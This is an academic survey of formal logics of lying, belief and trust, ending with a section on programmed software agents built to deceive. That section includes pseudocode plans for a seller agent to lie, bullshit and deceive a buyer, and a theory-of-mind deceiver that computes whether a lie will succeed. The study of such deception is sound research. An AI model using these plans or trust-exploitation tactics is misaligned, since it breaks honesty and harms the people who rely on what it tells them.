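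If Anne lies first by saying "I know your number", Bill sees at once that it's a lie, because he has 3 and she couldn't know that with either 2 or 4. If he had 1, he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0. Anne doesn't know whether he has 1 or 3, so she can't tell in advance whether the lie will work.

### Announcements that make themselves true

Bill's lie became true only because Anne answered it. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, ask which false statements become true as soon as someone announces them. They use the logic in which an outsider speaks and every hearer accepts what he says. A sentence φ is a true lie if [¡φ]φ holds at every world of every model in the class under discussion, usually the KD45 models. There are four ways for a sentence's truth value to behave:

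| Name | Before | After | Always true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | True | True | [!φ]φ | p |
| Self-refuting | True | False | [!φ]¬φ | p ∧ ¬B_b p |
| True lie | False | True | [¡φ]φ | p ∨ B_b p |
| Impossible lie | False | False | [¡φ]¬φ | p |

A basic fact is successful and also an impossible lie, because saying that a broken car works doesn't repair it. Moore's sentence, "p, and b doesn't believe p", is self-refuting, but it is also an impossible lie. If it is false because p is false, p stays false after the lie. If it is false because b already believes p, he goes on believing it.

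The example of a true lie, p ∨ B_b p, means "either this car has never been in an accident, or you believe that it hasn't". At w2 both halves are false, since the car has crashed and b has no opinion. At w1 the first half is true. When the outsider announces the sentence, b loses his arrows to w2 and keeps those to w1. At w2 he now falsely believes p, so the second half is true and the lie has become true.

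The same thing happens in every KD45 model where the sentence is false. Since b doesn't believe p, by principle 5 he doesn't believe it in any world he considers possible, so the sentence can be true in those worlds only if p is. After the announcement, his arrows lead only to worlds where p is true, and he believes p. If he considered p possible beforehand, he still has at least one arrow and his beliefs are consistent. Ågotnes and colleagues call such a lie believable. "You believe that this car has never been in an accident" (B_b p) is also a true lie, but an unbelievable one. If it is false, b is certain that it is false, so the announcement removes all his arrows and he believes everything, including p.

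Ågotnes and colleagues conjectured that every true lie is also successful, but found a counterexample. In the car example, it is roughly the sentence "either the car is sound and you have no opinion, or it has crashed and you think it's sound". (Their formula adds a third alternative, that b's beliefs are inconsistent.) The sentence is true at w1, but announcing it gives b an opinion, which makes it false. It is false at w2, but announcing it makes b think that the car is sound, which makes it true.

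### Which true lies exist, and what repetition does

Whether there are any true lies depends on the conditions on the arrows. If there are no conditions, the only true lies are sentences that can never be false. Suppose φ is a true lie. An announcement changes nothing at a world with no arrows, so a false φ would stay false there, and φ must therefore be true at every such world. Now take a world whose arrows all lead to worlds without arrows. φ is true at all of those, so announcing it deletes no arrows, and again φ must already be true. Repeating this step covers every model in which all chains of arrows end. The result extends to all other models because each formula can describe chains only up to some fixed length. In KD45 models every world has an arrow, so this argument doesn't apply, and all four types of sentence exist.

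Ågotnes and colleagues prove that for any infinite sequence of "true" and "false", some sentence in some KD45 model takes those values as the outsider announces it repeatedly, while everyone's beliefs stay consistent. The simplest version of their construction, which doesn't yet satisfy KD45, has a branch of every finite length leading from the actual world. The sentence is false at the end of every branch, so each announcement removes the last world from each branch. The sentence's value at the actual world depends on whether p is true at the end of the branch that now has one step left. By choosing where p is true along the branches, a modeller can produce any sequence of values. To get consistent beliefs, Ågotnes and colleagues replace each arrow with a pair of steps belonging to two different agents.

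These sequences depend on the choice of model. No sentence that can be false goes from false to false to true in every model where it starts out false. If one did, it would be false after the first announcement, so by the same rule it would stay false after the second instead of becoming true.

Ågotnes and colleagues also give a way to recognise believable true lies from their form when there is a single hearer with consistent beliefs. They adapt a method that Holliday and Icard used for successful sentences. They first rewrite the sentence as a list of alternatives, each combining facts, things the hearer believes and things he considers possible, with no beliefs about beliefs. An announcement can't change the facts, and it can only add beliefs and remove possibilities. So a false alternative can become true only if its facts already hold, its possibilities survive and the announcement adds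 the missing beliefs. They then look for a consistent situation where the sentence is false and believable, but every alternative whose facts hold and whose possibilities survive still lacks a belief after the announcement. If there is no such situation, the sentence is a believable true lie. Nobody has found a comparable test for several hearers.

### Private lies

Statements about plans can also become true because people act on what they hear. In a story that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from a Chinese folktale, Yingtai and Shanbo will each go to a party only if they believe that the other is going. Neither plans to go. Their friend Mei tells each of them privately that the other is coming. Both then go, so both of her lies become true.

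Mei couldn't have done this with a public announcement, because Shanbo would have known that "Shanbo is coming" was false. She lies to each of them privately instead, and Ågotnes and colleagues represent this with action models in which Shanbo doesn't notice what Mei tells Yingtai. They then need assignments, which are operations that change the facts. Yingtai's assignment makes "Yingtai is coming" true if she believes that Shanbo is coming, and his works the same way. At the end, each of them expects the other to be surprised. A car seller can use the same trick by telling each of two customers that the other is about to make an offer.

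False words can also come true for reasons unrelated to their content. In another Chinese story, the general Pang Juan lights a torch to read the carved words "Pang Juan dies under this tree", and enemy soldiers waiting nearby attack when they see the light. He dies there, but he would have died whatever the words had been. Ågotnes and colleagues can model this as a lie followed by an assignment that makes the sentence true. Without an operator for agency, however, the model does not show that the soldiers killed him or that the torchlight led to his death.

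### "I am lying"

Someone who says "I am lying" makes a statement about that very statement. Tzouvaras, in *Logic of Knowledge and Utterance and the Liar*, treats lying as something a speaker does intentionally, and argues that the paradox then turns into an ordinary true or false sentence. Each of his three definitions of lying gives "I am lying" a different meaning, with different results:

| "I am lying" means | If the speaker doesn't know it means this | If she does |
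|---|---|---|
| I do not know this | True, and she doesn't know it | Contradiction |
| I know that this is false | False, and she doesn't know it | Contradiction |
| I don't know whether this is true | Either true and not known to be true, or false and known to be false | False, and she knows it |

The definition in the first row seemed to make the sentence odd but consistent. It is consistent only if the speaker doesn't know what her own sentence means. Suppose she does know what it means. If she knew the sentence to be true, it would be true, and so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know it. By principle 5, which Tzouvaras's logic includes, she knows that she doesn't know it. But that is what the sentence means, so she does know it, which is a contradiction. Tzouvaras claims to resolve the paradox "or at least some of its variants", and the qualification is needed because only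 the definition in the last row works for a speaker who understands her own sentence.

His operator for uttering also does not model speech closely, because a rule of his system implies that the speaker utters every theorem of the logic.

A different objection is that lying was never the source of the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* holds that the puzzle is essentially about truth, not intentions or social norms. The usual version is therefore "this sentence is false". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* explains that if the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. The University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox* recommends this wording because "I am lying" refers to a speech act and risks ambiguity. A definition of lying doesn't help with a sentence that has no speaker, so Tzouvaras has at most solved the version that depends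 on a speaker.

Replacing knowledge with belief doesn't remove the difficulty for that version. Heidenreich finds Caminada's definition of lying, saying p while believing ¬p, very similar to one of Tzouvaras's but without its unnecessary parts. Under Caminada's definition, "I am lying" means "I believe that this is false". Suppose a speaker understands this and her beliefs satisfy KD45. If she believes that the sentence is false, then by principle 4 she believes that she believes this, so she also believes that the sentence is true, and D rules out believing both. If she doesn't believe that it is false, then by principle 5 she believes that she doesn't, so she believes that it is false after all, which is a contradiction.

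BIC's definition of lying does better because it requires the speaker to intend to be believed. If a says "I am lying" without meaning b to believe it, she isn't lying. She believes that she isn't, and the sentence is false. If she does mean him to believe it, the contradiction returns. So in BIC, nobody who understands the sentence can use it to try to convince someone else that they are lying.

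## When a hearer should trust a source

The credulous, sceptical and revising hearers treat every speaker alike unless the modeller specifies otherwise. Sakama and colleagues quote a complaint about Arcol, a language for communication between software agents. Its users must make only sincere assertions and may assume that everyone else does too. Such a language is unsuitable for electronic commerce, where a seller may have reasons to lie. A buyer needs to decide whether to believe a particular seller on a particular subject, and logics of trust have formulas for this.

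### Belief, information and trust

C.-J. Liau published an influential logic of this kind in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2003. It has three operators. B_b is belief, with the KD45 principles. Another operator records that b has received information from a, and since it does the same job as C_ab φ, the same symbol will do. The new one is T_ba φ, "b trusts a's judgement on φ". The central axiom connects them:

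B_b C_ab φ ∧ T_ba φ → B_b φ

If b believes that a has told him φ and trusts her judgement on φ, then he believes φ. This axiom applies to lies and honest statements alike, because it doesn't depend on whether φ is true or whether a believes it.

The axiom makes it hard to model the buyer who has found the garage bill. Suppose he believes that the car has crashed, trusts a on p ("this car has never been in an accident") and hears p from her. By the axiom he believes p, but he already believes ¬p, and D rules out believing both. So the logic has no model of this buyer at the moment when a surprises him. In any model where he hears p from her, he has either already stopped believing ¬p or doesn't trust her on p.

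Unlike belief, Liau's trust is not closed under logical consequence. If b trusts a on φ, he also trusts her on any sentence logically equivalent to φ, but not necessarily on what follows from φ. One reason is that b may trust a whether she affirms or denies φ. *Trust-based belief change* (Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel 2014) gives the example of an investor, Bill, who trusts Mary whether she judges that a share will rise or that it won't. If trust behaved like belief, Bill would have to trust her on the contradiction that the share both will and won't rise.

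Closure would also let a seller convince b of claims on which he doesn't trust her. Suppose b trusts a about the number of previous owners but not about accidents. If trust extended to consequences, he would also trust her on "it has had one owner or it has never been in an accident". Suppose he also knows from the registration papers that there were three owners. If she makes this statement, he will believe it, rule out the first half, and conclude that the car has never been in an accident.

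### The honest fool and the competent liar

In Liau's basic logic, b can believe p on a's word without believing that a believes it. Pearce and Uridia (2015), in *Trust, Belief and Honesty*, study extensions that tie trust to the agents' beliefs. Liau's own stronger notion, cautious trust, does this with one more axiom:

T_ba φ → B_b((C_ab φ → B_a φ) ∧ (B_a φ → φ))

A hearer b who trusts a source a on φ must believe that a would say φ only if she believed it (honesty), and that she would believe φ only if it were true (competence). The central axiom can then be derived rather than assumed. If b also believes that a told him φ, it follows by principle K that b believes B_a φ, and then that b believes φ.

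Trust can therefore fail because the hearer doubts either the source's competence or her honesty. If b thinks that a is an honest fool, who believes and repeats whatever the previous owner told her, he learns from her statement what she believes but nothing about the car. If he thinks that she is a competent liar who has inspected the car thoroughly, her real opinion would settle the question, but he has no reason to think that her words express it. He then learns nothing from her statement, not even what she thinks. Leturc and Bonnet, in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, introduce a separate operator for trust in a source's sincerity, whereas Liau and many others had studied trust in reliability.

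Suppose a says p and p is false. Then exactly one of the two conditionals about p has failed. If she believed p, she was sincere but mistaken, so "if she believes p, then p is true" failed. If she didn't believe p, she was insincere, and that conditional holds only because she didn't believe p.

The logic of lying announcements also separates trust in a speaker's honesty from trust in her competence. Its credulous hearer always trusts the speaker's honesty. The success of a's lie about p depended on b believing B_a p → p, which is trust in a's competence on p.

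### Six properties of a source

Robert Demolombe drew finer distinctions, in *Reasoning About Trust* (2004), and earlier papers. He considered three things, namely what the source says, what she believes and what is true, and the conditionals that run between them in each direction. Trust in a property means believing the corresponding conditional. The versions below follow Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, with a as the source:

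| b trusts a's | when he believes | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | C_ab φ → B_a φ | She says it only if she believes it |
| Competence | B_a φ → φ | She believes it only if it is true |
| Validity | C_ab φ → φ | She says it only if it is true |
| Cooperativity | B_a φ → C_ab φ | If she believes it, she says it |
| Vigilance | φ → B_a φ | If it is true, she believes it |
| Completeness | φ → C_ab φ | If it is true, she says it |

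Chaining the conditionals shows that trust in a source's sincerity and competence implies trust in its validity, and that trust in its vigilance and cooperativity implies trust in its completeness. The converse implications don't hold. A patient may trust the validity of what a doctor says about a diagnosis because he thinks she is passing on the findings of a sincere and competent assistant, while doubting her own sincerity and competence. Trust in competence isn't enough without trust in sincerity. A patient who thinks his doctor wants to spare him bad news won't believe her when she says he doesn't have cancer, however competent he thinks she is.

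Trust in a source's completeness lets a hearer draw conclusions from the source's silence. Amgoud and Demolombe's example is a guard whose job is to warn the residents of a building when the lift breaks down. Residents who trust his completeness, and have heard nothing, conclude that the lift is working. The car seller a can exploit this kind of trust by not mentioning an accident. If the buyer b thinks that she would know about any accident (vigilance) and would mention it (cooperativity), he concludes from her silence that there wasn't one. Withholding depends on trust as much as lying does, but on different kinds of trust, so a buyer who believes nothing that a says can still be deceived if he takes her silence as a good sign.

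All six definitions use the ordinary conditional, so they attribute trust too easily in some cases. Suppose b is certain that a will never admit to an accident. He then believes "if she tells me that it crashed, then she believes it", simply because he thinks the "if" part is false. He therefore counts as trusting her sincerity about accidents, but only because he expects her to hide them. In *Graded Trust*, Demolombe treats trust as a belief about a regularity in the source's behaviour, which is closer to the ordinary notion, and grades the belief and the regularity separately. A buyer who is certain that a seller usually tells the truth has a different attitude from one who is only fairly confident that she always does.

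### Which situations a source can tell apart

Demolombe's definitions specify what b may infer from a statement, but not how he should combine it with what he already believes. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, add a step before belief revision that filters the statement according to its source. In their example, a doctor examining a patient's throat tells the patient that he has a viral infection and that the jewel in his necklace isn't a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

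They represent his trust as a partition, a division of the possible situations into groups. He trusts the doctor to tell situations in different groups apart, but not situations in the same group. One of her groups contains the two situations where he is ill, with a real diamond or a fake one, and the other contains the two where he is well. He then proceeds as follows:

1. He finds the situations where the report is true. Here there is just one, in which he is ill and the diamond is fake.
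2. He adds every situation in the same group as one of these, which brings in "ill, with a real diamond".
3. He revises his beliefs by this enlarged set, moving to whichever of its situations he finds most plausible. Since he thought that the diamond was real, he now believes that he is ill and that it is real.

The hearer ignores the source completely if all situations are in one group, and revises his beliefs as though the report were certain if each situation is in its own group.

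Partial trust of this kind can produce odd results, as in what Booth and Hunter call the Dead Battery Problem. A lamp takes two batteries. It shines brightly if both work, dimly if one does and not at all if neither does. You supply a battery that you believe is good, and an adversary supplies the other. He tests the lamp in private, and you trust him only to tell bright, dim and dark apart. If he reports that his battery works, you shouldn't accept this, because he may have seen a dim light and attributed it to his own battery. But you accept a report that his battery is dead, and also a report that both batteries work, since the latter could only mean a bright light.

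So an adversary who wants you to believe that his battery works should make the stronger claim that both batteries work. Booth and Hunter prove that trust-sensitive revision is open to this sort of manipulation, and call it neither surprising nor undesirable, because trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. This is a good defence if he saw a bright light. But suppose he saw a dim one and concluded that his battery worked and yours was dead. He then lies that both work to convince you that his does, which he sincerely believes, and you believe the whole claim. The partition represents your confidence in his eyesight but not in his honesty.

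In Booth and Hunter's model, b trusts a on φ exactly when he trusts her on ¬φ, a symmetry that Liau had also suggested. This is reasonable for expertise, since anyone who can recognise a crashed car can recognise a sound one, but it is wrong for honesty. If a is selling her car and says that it has been in an accident, b should probably believe her, because she loses money by saying so. If she says that it hasn't, he should be careful. When only p is in question, the model allows just two partitions of the possible states, so b must trust a on both answers or on neither. Demolombe's definitions allow b to trust her sincerity on ¬p but not on p.

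In the earlier paper *Belief Revision and Trust*, Hunter (2014) said that dishonesty needs different treatment, since there is little reason to believe any part of a message from someone whose honesty one doubts. The seller's admission suggests that this claim is too strong.

### The seller and the mechanic disagree

Suppose b has no opinion about the car. The seller says it has never been in an accident, and a mechanic says it has. If b fully trusts both, then under Liau's axiom he would believe both p and ¬p, and in Booth and Hunter's model no situation is compatible with both reports. He therefore needs degrees of trust, so suppose he trusts the seller to degree 1 and the mechanic to degree 3, on a scale from 0 to 5.

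Hunter defines the distance between two situations, for a given source, as the degree to which b trusts that source to tell them apart. When reports conflict, b raises a threshold step by step and, for each source, merges any situations no further apart than the threshold, until the reports are compatible. At threshold 1, the seller's two situations merge, so b learns nothing about accidents from her report. The mechanic's situations stay separate, so b believes that the car has crashed. The order of the reports doesn't matter because they count as simultaneous. How much more b trusts the mechanic doesn't matter either, since b would believe the mechanic just as fully if b trusted the seller to degree 2.

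Merging doesn't produce a partition for all the distances Hunter allows, although he claims it does. Suppose that "scratched" is at distance 1 from both "undamaged" and "wrecked", which are at distance 2 from each other. At threshold 1, "scratched" merges with both, but "undamaged" and "wrecked" don't merge with each other. The method needs a stronger condition, that no distance between two situations exceeds the larger of their distances to any third. Hunter's example of a general practitioner and a specialist satisfies this condition.

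Lorini and colleagues weigh the sources numerically. Each world has a number for how exceptional b finds it, with 0 for the most normal worlds, and the strength of his belief in φ is the lowest number of any world where φ is false. The buyer starts with 0 for both worlds. A statement from someone he doesn't trust on that point changes nothing. For trusted speakers there are two policies:

- Under the additive policy, the worlds where the statement is false go up by the degree of trust, and the worlds where it is true go down together until the most normal of them reaches 0.
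- Under the compensatory policy, the worlds where the statement is true go down by the degree of trust, stopping at 0. The others go up by the same amount, but only if b considered the statement possible beforehand.

The results for the car are:

| Order of speakers | Additive policy | Compensatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, then mechanic | b believes it crashed, strength 3 | b has no opinion |
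| Mechanic, then seller | b believes it is sound, strength 1 | b believes it crashed, strength 2 |

Lorini and colleagues point out that the additive policy favours whoever speaks last, even if b hardly trusts her. They introduce the compensatory policy to balance the sources. In their example, Mary, whom Bill trusts to degree 3, says that the share will rise, and then Jack, whom he trusts to degree 1, says that it won't. Bill ends up believing Mary with strength 3 − 1 = 2. This result depends on Mary speaking first. If the less trusted source speaks first, as in the top row, the more trusted one only cancels the existing belief, and the remaining 2 points of trust have no effect. A buyer using this policy could therefore end up undecided if a seller he barely trusts reaches him before the mechanic does.

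The seller can also repeat herself. The policies add up trusted statements, which is sensible when Mary and Jack agree, because their opinions are independent. But the formulas also add up statements repeated by the same speaker. Suppose the mechanic speaks first and b uses the compensatory policy. Each time the seller says that the car is sound, b's belief in the crash weakens by 1. After three repetitions he has no opinion, and after the fourth he believes her.

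A conflict is also evidence about the sources. In *Who's the Expert?* (2022), Joseph Singleton and Richard Booth suppose that b doesn't know in advance who is competent on what. Their language has formulas for expertise, so he can form beliefs about the sources as well as about the world. They assume that a source says something false only through lack of expertise. If the seller and the mechanic contradict each other, at least one of them is not an expert on accidents, and if b later sees a photograph of the wreck, he can conclude that the seller is not. But if the seller knows what happened to the car and is lying, the assumption leads b to mistake her for an honest non-expert.

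### Known truth-tellers and known liars

A liar can be informative if the hearer knows that she is one. Raymond Smullyan's knights-and-knaves puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Put two such people, a and c, behind the counter of a car dealership. Both know everything about each other and about the car, and b knows the rules but not who is which. They say:

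- a: "At least one of us is a knave."
- c: "This car has never been in an accident."

The first statement leaves four combinations to check:

| a | c | a's statement is | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | No, a knight wouldn't say it |
| Knight | Knave | True | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | True | No, a knave wouldn't say it |
| Knave | Knave | True | No, a knave wouldn't say it |

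So a is a knight and c is a knave. Everything c says is false, so the buyer learns from c's lie that the car has been in an accident. If he had merely distrusted c in Liau's sense, which means only not trusting him, he would have learned nothing from c's statement.

Fenrong Liu and Yanjing Wang formalized this reasoning in *Reasoning about Agent Types and the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever* (2013). Van Ditmarsch had called an earlier manuscript on agent types promising because its language can refer explicitly to truthful, lying and bluffing agents. Liu and Wang describe each type by a necessary condition for making an announcement. A knight announces φ only if φ is true, a knave only if φ is false, and a bluffer may announce φ in either case. When someone of unknown type speaks, the hearer removes each combination of facts and types in which that speaker could not have made the announcement,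 as in the table.

Conditions on truth work for islanders who are never mistaken, but Liu and Wang also consider subjective types, whose conditions concern what the speaker knows. If c were a subjective knave who had mixed up the papers, b could work out c's opinion of the car but not the car's history. The puzzle in their title, which comes from George Boolos, asks a questioner to identify three gods, one truthful, one lying and one answering at random, with three yes-or-no questions. The gods reply in a language the questioner doesn't understand. Liu and Wang show that the puzzle has no solution if the gods don't know one another's types.

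Real car sellers are neither knights nor knaves, because a seller who lied about everything would be nearly as useful to a buyer as an honest one. A more realistic seller says "it has crashed" only if she believes it, but says "it has never been in an accident" whenever that helps the sale. Her admission is informative and her denial is not, an asymmetry that the partitions couldn't represent.

### Where trust comes from

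In most of these logics, trust is an input. Hunter says that how an agent learns to trust another is beyond the scope of his paper. In the logic of Lorini and colleagues, no announcement changes anyone's trust. Under one of their axioms, b trusts a to a given degree after a statement exactly when he did before it, so the seller keeps her degree of 1 even if she repeatedly contradicts herself.

Some extensions derive trust from what happens in conversation. One version of Liau's logic adds questions and topics. The buyer can ask the seller something he already knows, such as the number of previous owners, and if her answer agrees with his beliefs, he can come to trust her on other matters under the same topic. Hunter and Tadey (2023), in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision*, present a tool that bases trust on the accuracy of past reports and uses it to determine how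 new reports change beliefs. A mechanic who was right about b's last three cars would have more influence on b's opinion of this one. In Costantini and Pitoni (2026), an agent's level of trust determines whether it acts by itself, delegates the task or holds back. Programmed agents can also keep trust scores for one another.

A record of true statements is direct evidence only of validity. The source may have been sincere and competent or, like the doctor with the assistant, simply well placed to repeat what others had found out. A record of false statements is also ambiguous, since each one may come from incompetence or from lying. The pattern of false statements can help, because an incompetent seller should sometimes say that an undamaged car has crashed, whereas a liar's false statements will nearly all raise the price. To use this evidence, a logic would have to record who gains from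 each statement, which an accuracy score does not do. A liar can exploit such a score by telling the truth about a dozen cheap cars before lying about an expensive one.

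## Programmed agents that decide to deceive

The definitions of lying and bullshit classify a statement after someone has made it, but a program that sells cars has to decide what to tell a buyer. The standard message language for such programs did not allow lying, so researchers who wanted to study deceptive programs had to drop one of its rules.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many of these programs have a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. A BDI agent stores its beliefs, which are a list of sentences about the world and other agents; its desires, or goals; a library of plans that the programmer has written; and its intentions, which are the plans it is carrying out. Each plan combines a trigger with a condition on the agent's beliefs and a series of steps.

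The agent runs in a loop:

1. It reads new messages and observations and updates its beliefs.
2. It picks an event to deal with, such as a new goal or a question from another agent.
3. It looks for a plan with a matching trigger whose condition its beliefs satisfy.
4. It adopts that plan as an intention and carries out the next step.

Suppose the seller a is a program of this kind with the goal of selling the car. A customer b asks about the mileage. The question triggers a plan whose condition is "I have a belief about the mileage" and whose only step is to send b the figure.

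Jason, a language for writing such agents, extends AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996. If the seller's program tells b's program that a car is safe, b's list of beliefs can gain the entry

safe(car1)[source(seller)]

The label in brackets records who told him. The logic of lying announcements changes b's beliefs but keeps no such record. A programmer could use the label to make b delete everything the seller told him once he catches her lying, but would have to write that rule. Jason also distinguishes an agent whose list lacks safe(car1) from one whose list contains ¬safe(car1), a distinction that a program needs to separate bluffs from lies.

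### A message that cannot be a lie

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published a standard language for messages between agents. Each message has a type, such as *inform* or *request*, and the standard defines each type by its precondition and its intended effect. For a to inform b that φ, these are:

- precondition: B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a(Bif_b φ ∨ Uif_b φ)
- intended effect: B_b φ

Bif_b φ means that b believes φ or believes ¬φ. Uif_b φ means that b has no firm belief but thinks one of the two more likely. So a must believe φ and must not think that b already has a view about it.

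The seller believes ¬p, that the car has been in an accident. By principle D she does not believe p, so she cannot inform b that p. If her program sends the message anyway, it breaks the rules of the language. The same condition excludes bluffs. But if she thinks b has heard nothing about last week's inspection, she may inform him that the car passed it, expecting him to conclude that the car has never crashed. She may also keep quiet about the accident. The standard therefore rules out lies and bullshit but permits half-truths and withholding.

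The complaint about Arcol was that a language of sincere assertions is useless in commerce. Icard and colleagues also mention the objection that nobody can check the precondition from outside. A company whose program deals with a rival's program sees the messages but not the rival program's list of beliefs, so it can't tell whether the rival is following the standard. Some researchers have therefore redefined the messages in terms of social commitments or of what the parties have publicly established. On the commitment approach, the seller who says p becomes publicly answerable for p, whatever she believes. A lie is then a legitimate message that creates a commitment she can't honour. But an honest seller who is wrong about the car makes the same commitment, so commitments alone don't distinguish lies from mistakes.

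A program can represent lying by keeping the agents' beliefs but dropping the requirement that messages match them. Icard and colleagues do this in their program about *The Wall*, where Pablo's statements are FIPA *inform* messages, but he can send one whose content he disbelieves.

### Early deceivers

Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in his essay *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* that agents would deceive on purpose, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting confidential information. A program that guards a customer's medical records may need to mislead a caller about whether the records exist.

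In *Deceiving in GOLEM: How to Strategically Pilfer Help*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis (1998) studied deception as a way to get help from other agents. Someone who wants help she doesn't need has to mislead the helper about herself, for instance by making him think she can't do the job alone. The definition of withholding covers a seller who hides her ability to change a tyre so that a colleague will do it.

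De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003), in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, built a simulator of deceptive agents whose mental states are represented probabilistically, and applied it to Turing's imitation game. In that game, an interrogator questions players he can't see, and one player tries to make him misidentify them. When a machine takes this role, its objective is to deceive the interrogator.

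The car sale shows why probabilities help a deceiver. Suppose b thinks it equally likely that the car has and hasn't crashed, and the seller can truthfully say one of two things. She estimates how common he thinks each is:

| Statement | Among sound cars | Among crashed cars | His probability that the car is sound, after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It passed its last inspection" | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
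| "It has had one owner" | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |

The seller should mention the owner. The definition of a half-truth can't represent this choice, because it requires b to believe a conditional such as "if it has had one owner, it has never crashed", and he doesn't fully believe the conditional for either statement. A seller who reasons with probabilities can compare two statements that would each make b a little more confident, but someone has to supply her with estimates of what b thinks.

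Another 2003 program, described in *Towards deception in agents*, focused on how agents respond to deception. It was a test-bed of BDI agents with possible-world semantics that collaborated and could pass on deceptive information. The agents ranged from benevolent to selfish and differed in trustworthiness. Some had "mood swings" when others deceived them, while others hardly reacted. The experimenters measured how different levels of trustworthiness affected the group's performance.

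### From definitions to plans

Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, programmed an agent that could do all three, in a setting that included a car sale. A programmer can turn the definitions into plans by using them as conditions for speaking. In readable pseudocode, with the seller as the agent, such plans might look like this:

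```
TRIGGER: b asks whether φ is true

PLAN "lie"
  IF    I believe ¬φ
  AND   I want b to believe φ
  THEN  tell b that φ

PLAN "bullshit"
  IF    I believe neither φ nor ¬φ
  AND   I want b to believe φ
  THEN  tell b that φ

PLAN "deceive"
  IF    I believe ¬ψ
  AND   I want b to believe ψ
  AND   I believe that b would infer ψ from φ
  THEN  tell b that φ
```

The plan for deceiving doesn't mention whether the seller believes φ, so it covers half-truths as well as lies told for a further purpose. It has much in common with BIC's formula for lying with an objective, O-LIE, which requires a to believe B_b(σ → φ). Because of its ordinary conditional, that formula wrongly covered the seller who claimed that the car had belonged to the Pope. In the representation that Panisson, Sarkadi and others developed for Jason, the seller instead stores an entry such as

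believes(b, inference(buy, safe))

which means that b can infer that he should buy the car from its being safe. If b thinks the story about the Pope is nonsense, no entry connecting it to the price appears on her list, so the problem doesn't arise.

The 2018 agent was certain about everything it represented. It didn't consider how much b trusted it or work through b's reasoning before choosing what to say.

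### A seller who simulates the buyer

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The deceiver starts with a list of the target's beliefs, adds the statement it is considering, and works out what the target would conclude. It then estimates how likely the deception is to succeed.

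Sarkadi and colleagues set three conditions for an interaction to count as deceptive. The target knows that he lacks some piece of information, which is why he asks. He doesn't yet have the belief that the deceiver wants him to reach. The deceiver has a model of his mind. If she has no such model and he happens to reach the belief she wants, they regard this as an accident. The condition about his existing beliefs excludes the buyer who has found the garage bill, because he would have to decide which of his beliefs to give up.

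In their example a dealer, here the seller a, is selling a BMW that she thinks is unsafe and not worth buying. The customer, b, doesn't know whether it is safe. He believes that a safe car is worth buying, and she knows that he does. When he asks about its safety, she tries out both answers:

1. If she says it is unsafe, he will believe this. He can't infer from it that he should buy the car, so this answer fails.
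2. If she says it is safe, he will believe that. Together with what he already believes, this implies that he should buy the car, which is what she wants him to believe.

Before she gives the second answer, she estimates her chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: b's trust in her, her skill at reading that trust, and her confidence in her model of his mind. In the example all three are 0.8, so her estimate is about 0.51. A reckless deceiver goes ahead if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. This seller is reckless, so she lies. A credulous customer believes a speaker he trusts to at least 0.25, and a sceptical one believes a speaker he trusts to at least 0.75. This customer is sceptical, but his trust is 0.8, so he believes her and concludes that he should buy the car.

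Sarkadi and colleagues implemented this in Jason, but their code differs from the plans in the pseudocode. The rule that makes the seller answer "safe" checks only that b has no opinion, that "safe" would lead him to the conclusion she wants, and that her estimate is high enough. It doesn't check what she believes about the car's safety, so she would have given the same answer about a safe car. Frankfurt's indifferent bullshitter behaves like this. BIC could not express his indifference, which here results from leaving out a condition on the seller's beliefs.

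### What a distrustful buyer does

If b doesn't trust the seller enough, the program makes him believe the opposite of what she says. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | b trusts her enough | b doesn't trust her enough |
|---|---|---|
| She says "safe" (a lie) | He decides to buy | He believes the car is unsafe |
| She says "unsafe" (the truth) | He believes the car is unsafe | He decides to buy |

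Sarkadi and colleagues work through a case in the bottom right-hand corner. The seller is cautious, and the buyer is sceptical, with trust of only 0.4. With skill and confidence at 0.8 as before, her estimate is about 0.26, so she tells him the truth rather than risk a lie. He thinks she is lying, concludes that the car is safe and wants to buy it, as she hoped. A reckless seller with the same estimate would have lied, and he would have correctly concluded that the car was unsafe.

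They call this "unintended deception" and treat it as their most significant result, because it means that scepticism can harm the sceptic. Under their definition, deception succeeds when the target reaches a belief that the deceiver desires and thinks false. O'Neill's formula is the same except that it uses intention instead of desire. Both definitions have the same weakness, since under either one the seller successfully deceives b even though she only answered him honestly.

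The result depends heavily on the rule that distrust means believing the opposite. If a distrustful buyer formed no opinion, as he would in Liau's logic of trust, the honest answer wouldn't mislead him. The rule is also hard to defend for moderate levels of trust. A sceptical buyer concludes that a statement is false even when his trust in it is 0.7, because that is below his threshold. Some people do reverse what they hear, however. Sakama and colleagues mention an experiment with Turing's game in which human judges often took a machine's truthful answers for a double bluff, and so classified it as human.

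A seller who understood such a buyer could deceive him by telling the truth, as Pavel does when he says he is going to Pinsk. The 2019 seller can't, because her simulation always assumes that b will believe what she says. She accounts for his distrust only afterwards, as a number that lowers her estimate. Sarkadi and colleagues say that planning a deception of this kind would require a higher-order theory of mind than their agents have.

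### What the programmer supplied

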